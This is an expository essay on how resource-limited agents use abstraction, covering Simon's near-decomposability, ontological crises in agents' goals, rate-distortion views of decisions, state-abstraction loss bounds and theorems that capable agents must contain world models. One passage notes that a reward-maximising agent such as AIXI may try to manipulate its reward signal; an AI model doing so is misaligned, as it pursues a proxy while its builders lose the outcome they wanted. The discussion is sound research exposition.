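The mathematical version uses a table of the rates at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles. Grouping the cubicles by room puts all the large entries in square blocks along the diagonal and leaves every entry outside the blocks smaller than some small number ε. Simon reports a proof that any dynamic system with such a table has both the short-run and the long-run property. But he adds that this is a strong condition, which only "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems meet. The theorem therefore applies to the world only if the world is nearly decomposable, which is an empirical question.

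Simon thinks that the parts of a system often interact more strongly internally than with each other. Forces within molecules are generally stronger than forces between them, and people in an organisation generally deal more with their own department than with others. He gives consumption as an exception. Most goods in an economy depend closely on only a few others, but consumption is strongly linked to most of the economy because consumers buy from nearly every industry.

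Simon also gives a reason to expect complex things to have parts within parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each make watches from 1,000 pieces. Whenever the telephone rings, the unfinished assembly on the bench falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, then joins ten units into a larger one, and so on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each piece added, Simon estimates that Tempus will take about 4,000 times as long per watch. A fuller calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000, because his shortcut undercounts the work in Hora's successful assemblies. Simon uses the example to argue that complex things with stable intermediate stages have time to evolve, and that others mostly don't. He doesn't take the ratio seriously as a fact about evolution.

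This seems a good argument that complex systems will be made of smaller stable systems. It is a less direct argument that those smaller systems will interact only weakly once combined, which they must do for an agent to ignore their details.

### Worlds without weak links

Suppose instead that every street in the country led to a few others chosen at random from all 100,000. Knowing which city a street was in wouldn't help you work out where you could go from it, so a map of the cities would be useless for planning. The courier's computer would still be too small to represent everything in the world, so it would have to leave things out, but these coarse and fine maps would no longer help it. The necessity claim could therefore be true in a world where this argument for the levels claim fails.

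Our own world may contain more systems like this than we realise. Simon points out that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and computation than we have. He leaves open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because we miss the parts that aren't. His evolutionary argument persuades him that the first is "at least half the truth". He may be right, but the systems scientists have managed to understand are not a fair sample of all complex systems.

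Weak links may also not be enough. *Simon on complexity* (2013) observes that the 1962 paper does not discuss non-linearity, which is a problem for near-decomposability. In the building, heat flows in proportion to differences in temperature, so small differences shrink. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, they can grow. If an error doubles every two days, an error of 0.001 degrees will exceed a whole degree after 20 days. A forecaster predicting the temperature on a particular day can't leave out small local details for long, although she may still be able to predict the average for July.

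The physicist Walter Elsasser had raised a related worry about living things. He expected molecular details to influence a cell's behaviour at every level as time went on. Simon replied that the aspects of molecular structure that control slow development can be separated from those that control the cell's much faster chemistry. His claim is a conjecture about cells and would need to be checked again for each new kind of system.

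### When a better model has no place for the goal

The level of detail matters for an agent's goals as well as its predictions. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) explains that when an agent replaces its ontology, its original goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

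One of his examples is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its new model at all. The goal is high-level, but the agent had been using its low-level model to tell whether it was achieving the goal, so the change leaves it without a way to evaluate its plans.

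de Blanc tries to repair a much simpler case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. His method looks for a translation between the two models in each direction, so that either can simulate the other. If one translates a cell from the new model into the old, moves one step there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The models should also agree about what the agent will see.

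A computer searched for the translations with the least mismatch. In the best of 10 runs, the ends of the two corridors corresponded to each other. The second and fourth of the five cells corresponded to the second and third of the original four, and the new middle cell corresponded to each of the original middle cells with a probability of about one half. The agent's goal therefore became to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as intuition suggests.

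Other goals translate less cleanly. By the same method, an agent that had wanted to stand in the second of the four cells would give full value to the second of the five and about half value to the third. Its original goal doesn't determine whether this is right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies.

An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its own observations, since these stay the same when its model changes. AIXI has such a goal, because it maximises a reward signal. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

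Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people mostly escape these crises because everything they value exists only in high-level models. Someone who wants a warm house does not have to reconsider that goal when she learns quantum mechanics, because she never defined warmth in terms of atoms. This is a reason to keep a high-level model that does not depend on the details of any particular low-level one, even if the agent could do all its predicting at the low level. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge a limit to this argument in a footnote, where they say they would also like to know what happens to values when the high level changes radically. Someone who leaves money to protect a species of frog has this problem if biologists discover that it is really two species.

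### Doing without separate levels

A single map with variable resolution could provide much of the benefit of several maps. For the courier's trip, a computer could draw one map that shows the first and last cities street by street and each of the other 98 as a dot. This map has 98 + 2,000 = 2,098 nodes, almost exactly as many as the two-map method had to search. The agent still represents some places in more detail than others, but with only one abstraction.

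This works well for a courier who makes the same trip every day. A courier who might have to drive between any two cities would need 4,950 such maps, one for each pair. She probably can't store them all, so she has to make the one she needs by expanding two dots into streets, then collapsing the streets back into dots afterward. With a flexible map, an agent doesn't have to keep several separate models, but it still has to translate between coarse and fine descriptions.

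The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a more radical objection in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). He rejects the idea that an intelligent system should consist of processing units that communicate through representations, and instead builds it from parallel activities that each connect directly to the world through perception and action. He reports that mobile robots built this way operated without supervision in ordinary offices. On this view the world can serve as its own model, so a robot that can look at a doorway whenever it needs to has little reason to store a description of it.

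The courier could do something similar by following road signs. If a road is closed, she follows the diversion, with no maps to compare. This is a serious objection to any claim that an agent has to store models at several levels. But the signs also come in levels, with distant regions and cities on the motorway and street names near the destination. The courier is using levels that someone else worked out and put on the signs. She also can't use road signs to find out about things she can't yet see, such as whether snow will close a mountain pass 500 km away before she gets there. A robot's success in an office does not show that it could manage such a journey without a model.

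An agent may also have levels of detail without having a distinct part for each. A neural network trained to plan journeys might have no separate components for cities and streets, yet still treat the two differently in its calculations. In his doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) conjectures that the best learning agents will all use abstraction, even if some do so only implicitly. He reasons that an agent becomes more effective by specialising in the worlds it is likely to meet, and that specialising probably involves abstraction.

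Abel calls this speculative and worries that the conjecture is unfalsifiable without a way to test for implicit abstraction. He proposes a test that would try to determine which kinds of compression effective agents need. If it worked, the test could show that an agent discards information while staying effective. It would not by itself show that the agent keeps what remains at several levels of detail, so even a confirmed version of the conjecture would support the claim that agents must abstract more than the claim that they need several levels. Abel also proves that, under two assumptions, the loss from stacking abstractions grows at most in proportion to the number of levels. This shows that an agent can use many levels safely, but not that it has to.

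### Must, or usually?

Not every embedded agent needs more than one level of detail. A bacterium that steers by whether sugar is increasing needs only one for that task.

One can prove a much narrower version. Suppose a planner has to find routes between any two streets in the country, has time to examine only 3,000 nodes per trip, searches outwards from the start, and gets no help from signs. Each of its maps must also have the same level of detail everywhere. Searching the street map can mean examining 100,000 nodes, and any map it could search in time is too coarse to show every street, so no single map is enough. But each assumption matters. If the planner can vary the detail within a map, one map is enough for any given trip, and if it can read signs, it may not need to store a map at all.

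It still seems likely that agents with a broad range of tasks will have to treat the same things in more detail on some occasions than on others, whether or not they keep separate models to do so. This looser claim depends on the agents having limited time and on the links between parts of the world being mostly weak, but not on the agents being inside that world. A planner in another country with the same 3,000-node limit would need a coarse map just as much as the courier does.

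## How much detail a limited agent should keep

A limited agent has to leave something out, but that alone doesn't determine how much it should keep or which details matter most. We can calculate both, given a measure of how bad each mistake is and either a limit on the information the agent uses or a penalty for using more of it.

### The best use of five bits

Suppose someone will ask the agent with 5 bits of memory about each of the 20 fair coins, and it wants to give as few wrong answers as possible. If it stores the number of heads or the first five coins, as before, it will give at least 7.5 wrong answers on average. It can reduce the average to 6.25 by dividing the coins into five groups of four and storing the majority face of each group, using the group's first coin to break ties.

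No scheme can do much better than this. Each of the agent's 32 memory states corresponds to one guess at the whole arrangement. Each guess matches one arrangement exactly, is wrong by one coin for 20 others, by two coins for 190, and so on. The 32 guesses have to cover 1,048,576 arrangements, so even if the agent spread them out perfectly, most arrangements would differ from the nearest guess by five or six coins. The average error can't fall below 5.1 of the 20 coins, or 25.5%.

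The limit is slightly lower for an agent that stores many tables of coins together, still at 5 bits per table. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives it exactly. If D is the fraction of wrong answers, the agent needs at least R(D) bits per fair coin, where

R(D) = 1 − h(D), and h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

Five bits for 20 coins is a quarter of a bit per coin, so h(D) = 0.75 and D, the lowest error rate any code can achieve, is about 21.4%. With 10 bits the limit is 11.0%, with 15 it is 4.2%, and with 20 the agent can record every coin correctly. The first 5 bits therefore remove up to 28.6 percentage points of error, while the last 5 remove only 4.2.

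These figures apply only to questions about individual coins. The total number of heads fits exactly into 5 bits, and across many tables an average of about 3.2 bits per table is enough, because totals near ten are much more common than extreme ones. But the agent that stored the majority face of each group could guess the exact total only about a quarter of the time. The best five-bit summary of the coins therefore depends on the question the agent has to answer and how bad each kind of error is.

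### Putting a price on information

Errors usually matter to an agent only if they change what it does. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, therefore apply rate-distortion theory to decisions. Let w be the state of the world, a the agent's action and U(w, a) the utility of taking that action in that state. The agent's policy p(a | w) is the probability that it takes each action in each state. It chooses the policy that maximises

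expected U(w, a) − (1/β) × I(W; A).

I(W; A) is the mutual information between the state W and the action A, or how much one could learn about the state by seeing what the agent does. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing, and 3 bits for one that has a different response to each of eight equally likely states. Using an extra bit is worthwhile only if it raises expected utility by more than 1/β.

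The best policy is

p(a | w) = p(a) × exp(βU(w, a)) / Z(w),

where p(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all states, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to one. In effect, the agent starts from its habits and shifts towards whatever is good in the present state. If information is free, it always picks the best action. If information is extremely expensive, it ignores the state and does whatever works best on average.

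Using more information in a decision can be thought of as searching longer. Suppose the agent draws candidate actions from its habits until it accepts one. Genewein and colleagues show that the average number of candidates grows at least exponentially with the information used, so a decision that uses 3 bits takes at least 8 tries on average, and one that uses 10 bits takes at least 1,024. In their example of an agent with four ways to pick up a cup, about 1 bit is enough for 95% of the maximum utility, and the remaining 5% takes another bit.

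Another example shows how an agent merges states as the penalty for keeping detail rises. An online shop sees what a customer has bought and recommends something else. For someone who has bought a laptop, the ideal recommendation is a laptop sleeve, worth 3 units of utility. The best-selling item in the computer category is worth 2.2, and the best-selling electrical item of any kind 1.6.

To simplify the example, suppose there are 12 equally common purchases, in four categories of three, and that each of two departments contains two categories. A recommendation from the wrong group is worth nothing. The shop could then use any of the following policies:

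| Policy | Average utility | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal item for each purchase | 3.0 | 3.58 bits |
| Best-seller in the category | 2.2 | 2 bits |
| Best-seller in the department | 1.6 | 1 bit |
| Same item for everyone | 0.8 | 0 bits |

Below a penalty of about 0.50 per bit, the shop does best by recommending the ideal items. Between 0.50 and 0.60 it should treat all purchases in a category alike, between 0.60 and 0.80 all purchases in a department, and above 0.80 all purchases. A shop that can randomise its recommendations will switch at somewhat different penalties, and its last change will be gradual. Genewein and colleagues allow randomising in their solution and still find several abrupt changes as the penalty varies, mostly between recognisable levels of abstraction.

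The shop grouped laptops and monitors because the same recommendation works fairly well for both, so it didn't need a separate measure of their similarity. In another of the paper's simulations, an animal must respond to other animals of nine sizes. It can hunt the small and medium ones but must flee from the large ones. With about 2 bits for perception, the best sensor distinguished individual sizes of small prey, because each called for its own hunting technique. It also separated medium animals from large ones, but ignored differences within those two groups. When information used to choose an action was penalized more heavily, the best sensor also became less detailed and distinguished only predators from prey.

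### When a hierarchy pays

The same mathematics can produce abstractions at more than one level. Genewein and colleagues imagine a clinic that treats three diseases, one of the heart and two of the lungs, each of which comes in two types. If the six types are equally common, telling them apart takes about 2.6 bits of information. An automated test with three possible results can supply at most 1.58 bits, but a specialist who then distinguishes between two types can supply the remaining bit.

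If the clinic can't process that much information, it has to decide which distinctions matter most. When all six types are equally common, the best test separates the three diseases. The specialists then use all their capacity to identify the type of heart disease, because its general treatment works less well than those for the lung diseases. When heart disease is more common, the best test distinguishes its two types and groups all lung disease together, and a specialist works out which lung disease the patient has. The best coarse grouping therefore depends on how often each case occurs as well as on the clinic's goal.

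Using both levels was best only when the coarse level needed fewer resources per bit than the fine one and could not carry all the information by itself. Otherwise the optimal design moved all the processing to whichever level needed fewer resources. This supports the levels claim only for agents whose hardware meets these conditions. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this dependence on hardware is fundamental. They suggest that a hierarchy might also help when the task changes, because its upper levels might need little or no adjustment.

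The paper gives no proof that its method finds the best hierarchy, and the results sometimes depended on where the calculation started. For a single level, the method has been proven to converge to the best policy.

### Which states an agent can safely merge

A recommendation ends the shop's task, but most decisions affect which decisions come next. Reinforcement learning usually models this as a Markov decision process. In each state the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. There are several possible grounds for merging two states s and t:

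- by optimal action, if the same action is best in both;
- by optimal value, if Q*(s, a) = Q*(t, a) for every action a;
- by dynamics, if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of merged states.

States that match in their dynamics also match in their optimal values, and states that match in their optimal values also share a best action. The reverse is not true. Suppose a courier at either of two junctions can turn left and arrive in 30 minutes, or turn right and arrive in 40. The left turn leads to a coast road from one junction and a mountain road from the other, so the junctions have the same optimal values but different dynamics, unless her map also merges the two roads. At a third junction, she would arrive in 10 minutes by turning left and in an hour by turning right, so it shares only its best action with the other two.

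Merging by optimal action discards the most detail, and the merged map can still represent a perfect policy, but it might not help the courier find one. Suppose she can drive from home to an eastern junction, 10 minutes from her destination, or to a western junction, 50 minutes from it. She should turn left at both, so her map merges them into one junction that is on average 30 minutes from her destination. She then has no reason to prefer either road out of town, and if she tosses a coin she will lose 20 minutes on average. She can still follow the policy "drive east, then turn left", but she can't work out from the merged map that it is best.

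Merging by optimal value prevents this mistake for the goal that defined the values. Merging by dynamics also preserves predictions about which group the agent will reach after any sequence of actions. The courier could use such a map to plan a trip for a different purpose, as long as the new rewards don't differ within a group.

### What a slightly wrong grouping costs

Two states rarely match exactly. Abel studies four families of approximate grouping and proves that the policies they lead to lose only a limited amount. For groups based on optimal value, suppose that Q* differs by at most ε between any two merged states, for every action. Suppose also that the agent discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts for only γ times as much. Then if it follows the best policy for the merged states, it loses at most

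2ε / (1 − γ)².

The merged model replaces the value of each state with an average that is wrong by at most ε. This error carries into the values of earlier states, shrinking by a factor of γ at each step, so the total error is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate a bad action and underrate a good one by that amount each, which accounts for the factor of 2. It may also make such a mistake at every step, which accounts for the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

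For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so the agent can earn at most 10 in total. If ε = 0.01, its loss is at most 2, or a fifth of the maximum. If ε = 0.1, the bound is 20, which is more than the agent could earn and so guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.5, the agent would need ε to be at most 0.0025.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as agents plan further ahead. With γ = 0.99, the bound is a hundred times larger for the same ε. Actual losses may be much smaller, since the bound assumes that errors accumulate in the worst possible way. The bound is more useful as evidence that good approximate groupings exist than as a guide to how coarse a particular agent's groupings can be.

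### The price of a fixed abstraction

An agent may be unable to avoid a loss if its abstraction never changes. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, consider an agent that lives through K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. It sees the current state only through a fixed map that sorts states into X groups. Let η_R be the most that rewards differ within a group. Let η_P be the largest difference within a group in the probabilities of moving to the various groups, added up over those groups. They combine these into a single measure of mismatch:

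M = H × η_R + ½ × H² × η_P.

Differences in where an action leads matter more in long episodes because they affect every later step. Their results imply that the best policy for the merged model loses at most 2M per episode.

They also prove a bound in the other direction. The agent's regret is how far its total reward falls short of the best possible. For any agent that acts through such a map, there is some environment with a mismatch of at most M in which the expected regret is at least

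M × K / 64 + H × √(XK) / 600.

The proof requires episodes of at least 4 steps, at least 4 groups, at least as many episodes as groups, and a mismatch no larger than H. The first part of the formula is the loss from a bad grouping, which grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. The rest is the loss from learning, because the agent has to try both of its actions in every group to find out which is better. This loss grows only with the square root of K, so the loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

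A simple environment shows why the loss from a bad grouping never fades. At each step until it reaches a goal, the agent is placed at random in one of two rooms, which its map shows as the same room. Each room has two buttons, and the correct one is different in each room. The correct button has a 5% chance of sending the agent to the goal, where it earns 1 per step for the rest of the episode. The wrong button does nothing.

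An agent that can tell the rooms apart has a 5% chance of reaching the goal at each step. One that can't tell them apart presses the correct button half the time, so its chance is 2.5%. In episodes of 10 steps, the first earns about 1.60 per episode and the second about 0.85. More experience will not help the second agent, because everything it observes is equally likely in either room. After a million episodes, it will still earn 0.76 less per episode than the first. The general formula guarantees a loss of at least about 0.08 per episode for this amount of mismatch, so its constants make the bound very loose here.

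Kandemir and Çelikok's paper is a recent preprint, and they report that AI agents found the counterexamples behind their lower bounds. But the rooms example is simple enough to check by hand.

They also show that a standard learning algorithm achieves a regret of roughly the same form as the lower bound. This makes it possible to compare maps. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that an agent's total regret is LK + √(XK), where L is what it loses per episode because of its grouping:

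| Map | Groups (X) | Loss per episode (L) | Regret after 10,000 episodes | After 1 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 100 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 110,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 0.02 | 3,362 | 51,623 | 2,316,228 |
| Fine | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The coarse map is best for an agent that will live for fewer than about 73,000 episodes, the medium map for one that will live for between that and about 11.7 million, and the fine map for one that will live longer. An agent with a coarse map has less to learn, so it does well sooner, but it keeps making the same mistakes.

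A long-lived agent can therefore gain by starting with a coarse map and splitting its groups as it collects more data. The table doesn't show the best time to switch, because each agent in it keeps one map throughout. An agent with room for only 1,000 groups can't adopt the fine map, but it can still improve its abstraction by merging states where the differences matter little and using the freed groups to separate states where the differences matter more.

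Refinement doesn't always help. If the merged states have the same rewards and dynamics, splitting them only gives the agent more to learn. Even a large mismatch may not reduce the agent's reward if the same action is best in all the merged states. The lower bound applies to the worst environment for a given amount of mismatch, and the loss in an ordinary environment may be much smaller.

### Noticing that the map is too coarse

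An agent also needs a way to discover when it would gain from a finer map. Kandemir and Çelikok study an agent that chooses between maps by how well each map predicts its own labels. A coarse map can score best on this test even if it merges states that call for different actions, and the agent will never discover the error from the data it collects while using that map. In their example, the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

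Curiosity doesn't necessarily help. An agent rewarded for learning about its observations can provably prefer a worse action just because it leads to many different things to observe.

The agent does better if it judges every map by how well the map predicts the value of actions, because all the maps then predict the same thing. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the regret of one such algorithm grows roughly with the square root of K. The proof assumes that a correct map is among the candidates and that rewards depend only on the groups in that map. So an agent that would benefit from a better abstraction won't necessarily look for one, or recognise it.

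### Who does the calculation?

For some agents, mutual information may not be the right measure of the resources a decision takes. Genewein and colleagues point out that it sets the minimum any physical implementation needs, and that two devices could perform the same task with very different efficiency. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* allows a wider range of measures, under which the total for a decision made in stages need not equal the sum of the stages. A different measure might also change which groups are best.

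A more serious problem is that the calculations start from the detail that the agent is supposed to do without. The usual way to solve Genewein and colleagues' equations is to compute the utility of every action in every state, then adjust the policy repeatedly. With 20 coins and two possible actions, that means computing about two million utilities. An agent with that much capacity doesn't need a five-bit summary of the coins. Similarly, an agent that can group states by their exact optimal values has already solved the problem that the grouping was meant to simplify.

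Abel requires a good abstraction to preserve nearly optimal behaviour, be efficient to find, and reduce the time needed for planning or learning. The bound on lost value covers only the first requirement.

A designer with a large computer could work out a good abstraction and build it into a small robot. Evolution might also find one by trial and error, without any single organism doing the calculation. An agent on its own has to learn which states to merge while it acts, and Kandemir and Çelikok show how hard this can be. They construct a family of environments, each with S states that reduce to at most five groups. An agent that knows the groups in advance has regret that doesn't depend on S. For an agent that doesn't know them, and has no reason to favour any assignment of states to groups, the worst-case regret grows at least as fast as the square root of S, just as it would if the agent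 treated every state separately.

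## What theorems show that capable agents must represent

Counting states shows that a small agent must lose information about its world, but not that it keeps the information it needs. A selection theorem can show this by proving that any agent that performs well enough on some family of tasks must have a certain internal structure. Wentworth introduced the term in 2021. These theorems differ mainly in the range of tasks they cover, and an agent that can do more kinds of tasks generally has to know more about its world.

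### Good regulators

The oldest example is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady while the system around it varies, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and higher the more it varies.

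Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem makes several strong assumptions and shows only that a regulator which minimises entropy must respond deterministically to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby interpret this deterministic response as a model of the system, but the response may be the same in every state. For example, a bolt that keeps a door shut in all weather is a perfect regulator of the door, but you could learn nothing about the weather by examining the bolt. Low entropy also doesn't imply success, because an outcome that is always equally bad in the same way has zero entropy.

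Wentworth repaired the theorem in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) by making the regulator's task harder. His regulator receives data about the system's state but never sees the state itself. It has to store a summary of the data before it learns which of many possible tasks it faces, and then act on that summary. Wentworth argues that if the tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that allows the best possible performance on all of them is equivalent to a list of each state's probability given the data.

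For example, suppose you read a long weather report and leave a note for a friend, who will see only the note. If she only has to decide whether to take an umbrella, which is worth doing when the chance of rain is above 30%, you can write "take it" or "leave it". If she may also have to decide whether to plan a picnic, which is worth doing when the chance is below 10%, you have to tell her whether the chance is below 10%, between 10% and 30%, or above 30%. If she may face enough decisions with different thresholds, you have to give her the chance of rain itself. You can still leave out everything in the report that is irrelevant to that chance.

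So the note is an abstraction of the report, and the argument explains what the note can omit and what it must keep. But the argument applies only to regulators that perform perfectly.

### Coping with a changed world

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows what an agent must learn to cope with changes caused by interference with one of its environment's variables. If the agent performs well enough under a large enough set of these changes, even if not perfectly, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment.

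An agent that has seen wet streets only on rainy days can predict rain from wet streets, or the reverse. If someone washes the street with a hose, an agent that treats wet streets as a sign of rain will take an umbrella unnecessarily. To avoid this mistake, it has to know that rain causes wet streets and not the other way around.

Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments in this way requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. If nobody ever interferes with the street, it is enough to know how likely each action is to lead to each combination of rain and wet streets. These probabilities don't determine which of the two causes the other.

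### One environment, many goals

The 2025 theorem covers an agent with many goals in one environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other.

A goal is an instruction such as "eventually reach the kitchen, and at the next step turn on the dishwasher". It specifies whether each condition must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require conditions in sequence and offer alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

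The agent is a deterministic rule that picks an action based on its goal and everything that has happened so far. Its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the bound on its failure rate. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

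Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of every transition probability P(s′ | s, a), with a limit on the error. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) requires only that a world model capture aspects of an environment that help with understanding, prediction or decisions.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a gate with probability p, and an observer wants to find out p. The observer gives the robot an either-or goal: press the button ten times, and have the gate open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. It can't influence p, so it does best to pick the likelier one.

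If p is 0.3, the chance of more than 2 successes is 62%, and the chance of at most 3 is 65%. An ideal robot will therefore choose "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most r" when r is 3 or higher. The observer can work out from these choices alone that p is between about 0.26 and 0.36. By doing the same for every state, action and outcome, the observer can estimate the entire table of transition probabilities.

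A robot with a failure rate of δ will sometimes pick the less likely option, but only if that option is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. This can happen only when r is close to the average number of successes, so even an imperfect robot has to switch at roughly the right place. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true transition probability.

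If P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and the goal has depth n = 51, there is room for 25 attempts, because the first action uses up one condition and each attempt uses two. On average 12.5 attempts succeed, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The agent has to switch within about 2.5/√0.9 ≈ 2.6 successes of that average. Dividing by the 25 attempts gives an error of about 0.105.

The formula gives these values for other cases:

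| True probability | Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 451 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

Reducing the error tenfold requires goals about 100 times as deep. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of its best possible performance needs an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. But in the last row the error can be twice the transition's probability, so the agent needn't know whether that transition ever happens. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need only a sparse model of the more common transitions.

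### What it means to contain a model

The theorem shows that the agent's choices determine a world model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan. It still counts against Brooks's view that a robot can react directly to the world without a model. If a robot built that way could achieve all these goals, its reactions would encode the transition probabilities even if its designer hadn't given it a model.

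This result is less surprising than it sounds because of the goals chosen. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that the agent has to succeed at a class of goals equivalent to modelling individual transition probabilities, a class they find unnatural. For example, an agent that always bets well on how often a gate will open must know something about how often it opens.

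This objection is fair, but the theorem is still informative. The proof uses only about n goals for each transition, and Richens and colleagues expect many other sets of simple tasks to have the same effect. If they are right, an agent that learns ordinary tasks may need an accurate model too, but they leave identifying such tasks to future work.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that when every goal concerns only the next state, an optimal agent's choices place no limits on the transition probabilities. For example, suppose one lever opens the gate 90% of the time and another 60%. The agent should pull the first lever, but it should also pull the first if the chances are 20% and 10%.

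They conclude that such an agent doesn't need a world model. But it still has to know which lever is better. That ranking omits the probabilities but is enough to answer every query the agent has, so it is an abstraction, even though it isn't a model in their sense.

They also tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records for some agents than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. Yet the models recovered from the agents had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 4%.

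This suggests that the method can work even if an agent isn't competent at every goal. But 20 states are few enough for an agent to learn about all of them, so the experiment offers no evidence about agents that have to leave things out.

### How much a single goal requires

Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an agent with only one goal must know about its environment. The environment has n states (n no longer means the depth of a goal) and m possible actions in each. They start by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learn which policy is best for some reward that depends on the state. Learning this gives them exactly n × log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

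The reason is that swapping the effects of two actions in one state produces another, equally likely environment, where the best policy has those two actions swapped in that state. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore equally likely to be best, so learning which one is best gives as much information as learning the result of n rolls of a fair m-sided die.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, specifying the best policy takes about 46 bits, while a complete model consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent with one goal can therefore leave out most of what a general agent has to know.

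But even 46 bits is 2.3 bits for every state. In a world of 20 coins with two actions in each state, the same formula gives over a million bits, far more than an agent with a 5-bit memory can hold. The total is this large because the formula assumes that the best action in one state is no guide to the best action in another. A small agent can manage only if its world is regular enough for one rule to cover many states.

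### Random choices and average performance

An agent that chooses at random can conceal what it knows. Given an either-or goal, it could toss a fair coin and succeed half the time. Because no agent's success rate can exceed 100%, the coin-tosser's failure rate on such goals is at most one half, even though its choices reveal nothing about what it knows.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an observer can recover a model from an agent with any failure rate below one half. The observer has to look at how likely the agent is to choose each option. The guarantee is also weaker than before. With 25 attempts, a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

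Cifuentes also extends the theorem to partly observed environments and reduces the number of goals the agent has to achieve. In the original proof, "at most r successes" covers every order in which the successes could come, so a single goal may contain a huge number of alternatives. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives each, and the error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

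Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops the requirement that the agent do well at every goal and asks only that its average regret be low. Regret is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. Suppose the better of two bets wins 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. If an agent's regret on such bets averages 0.1, it must pick the worse bet 15% of the time. When the two bets have nearly equal chances of winning, low regret reveals much less, because picking the worse one barely lowers the agent's chance of success. Nayebi shows that low average regret still limits the average error of the recovered model, though individual probabilities may be far off.

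### What the agent has to remember

Suppose two histories leave an agent looking at the same scene, but some event has a 75% chance after one and a 25% chance after the other. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it will bet the same way in both and be right half the time on average. It could have been right 75% of the time, so it loses a third of its possible success. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with low enough regret can't often have the same memory after histories that call for opposite bets by a clear margin.

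An agent that only has to say whether an event is more likely than not can treat 60% and 90% alike, so it needn't remember the probabilities themselves. To make it distinguish them, Nayebi offers it a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. If the agent makes no mistakes on ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances, the probabilities recovered from its choices have a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

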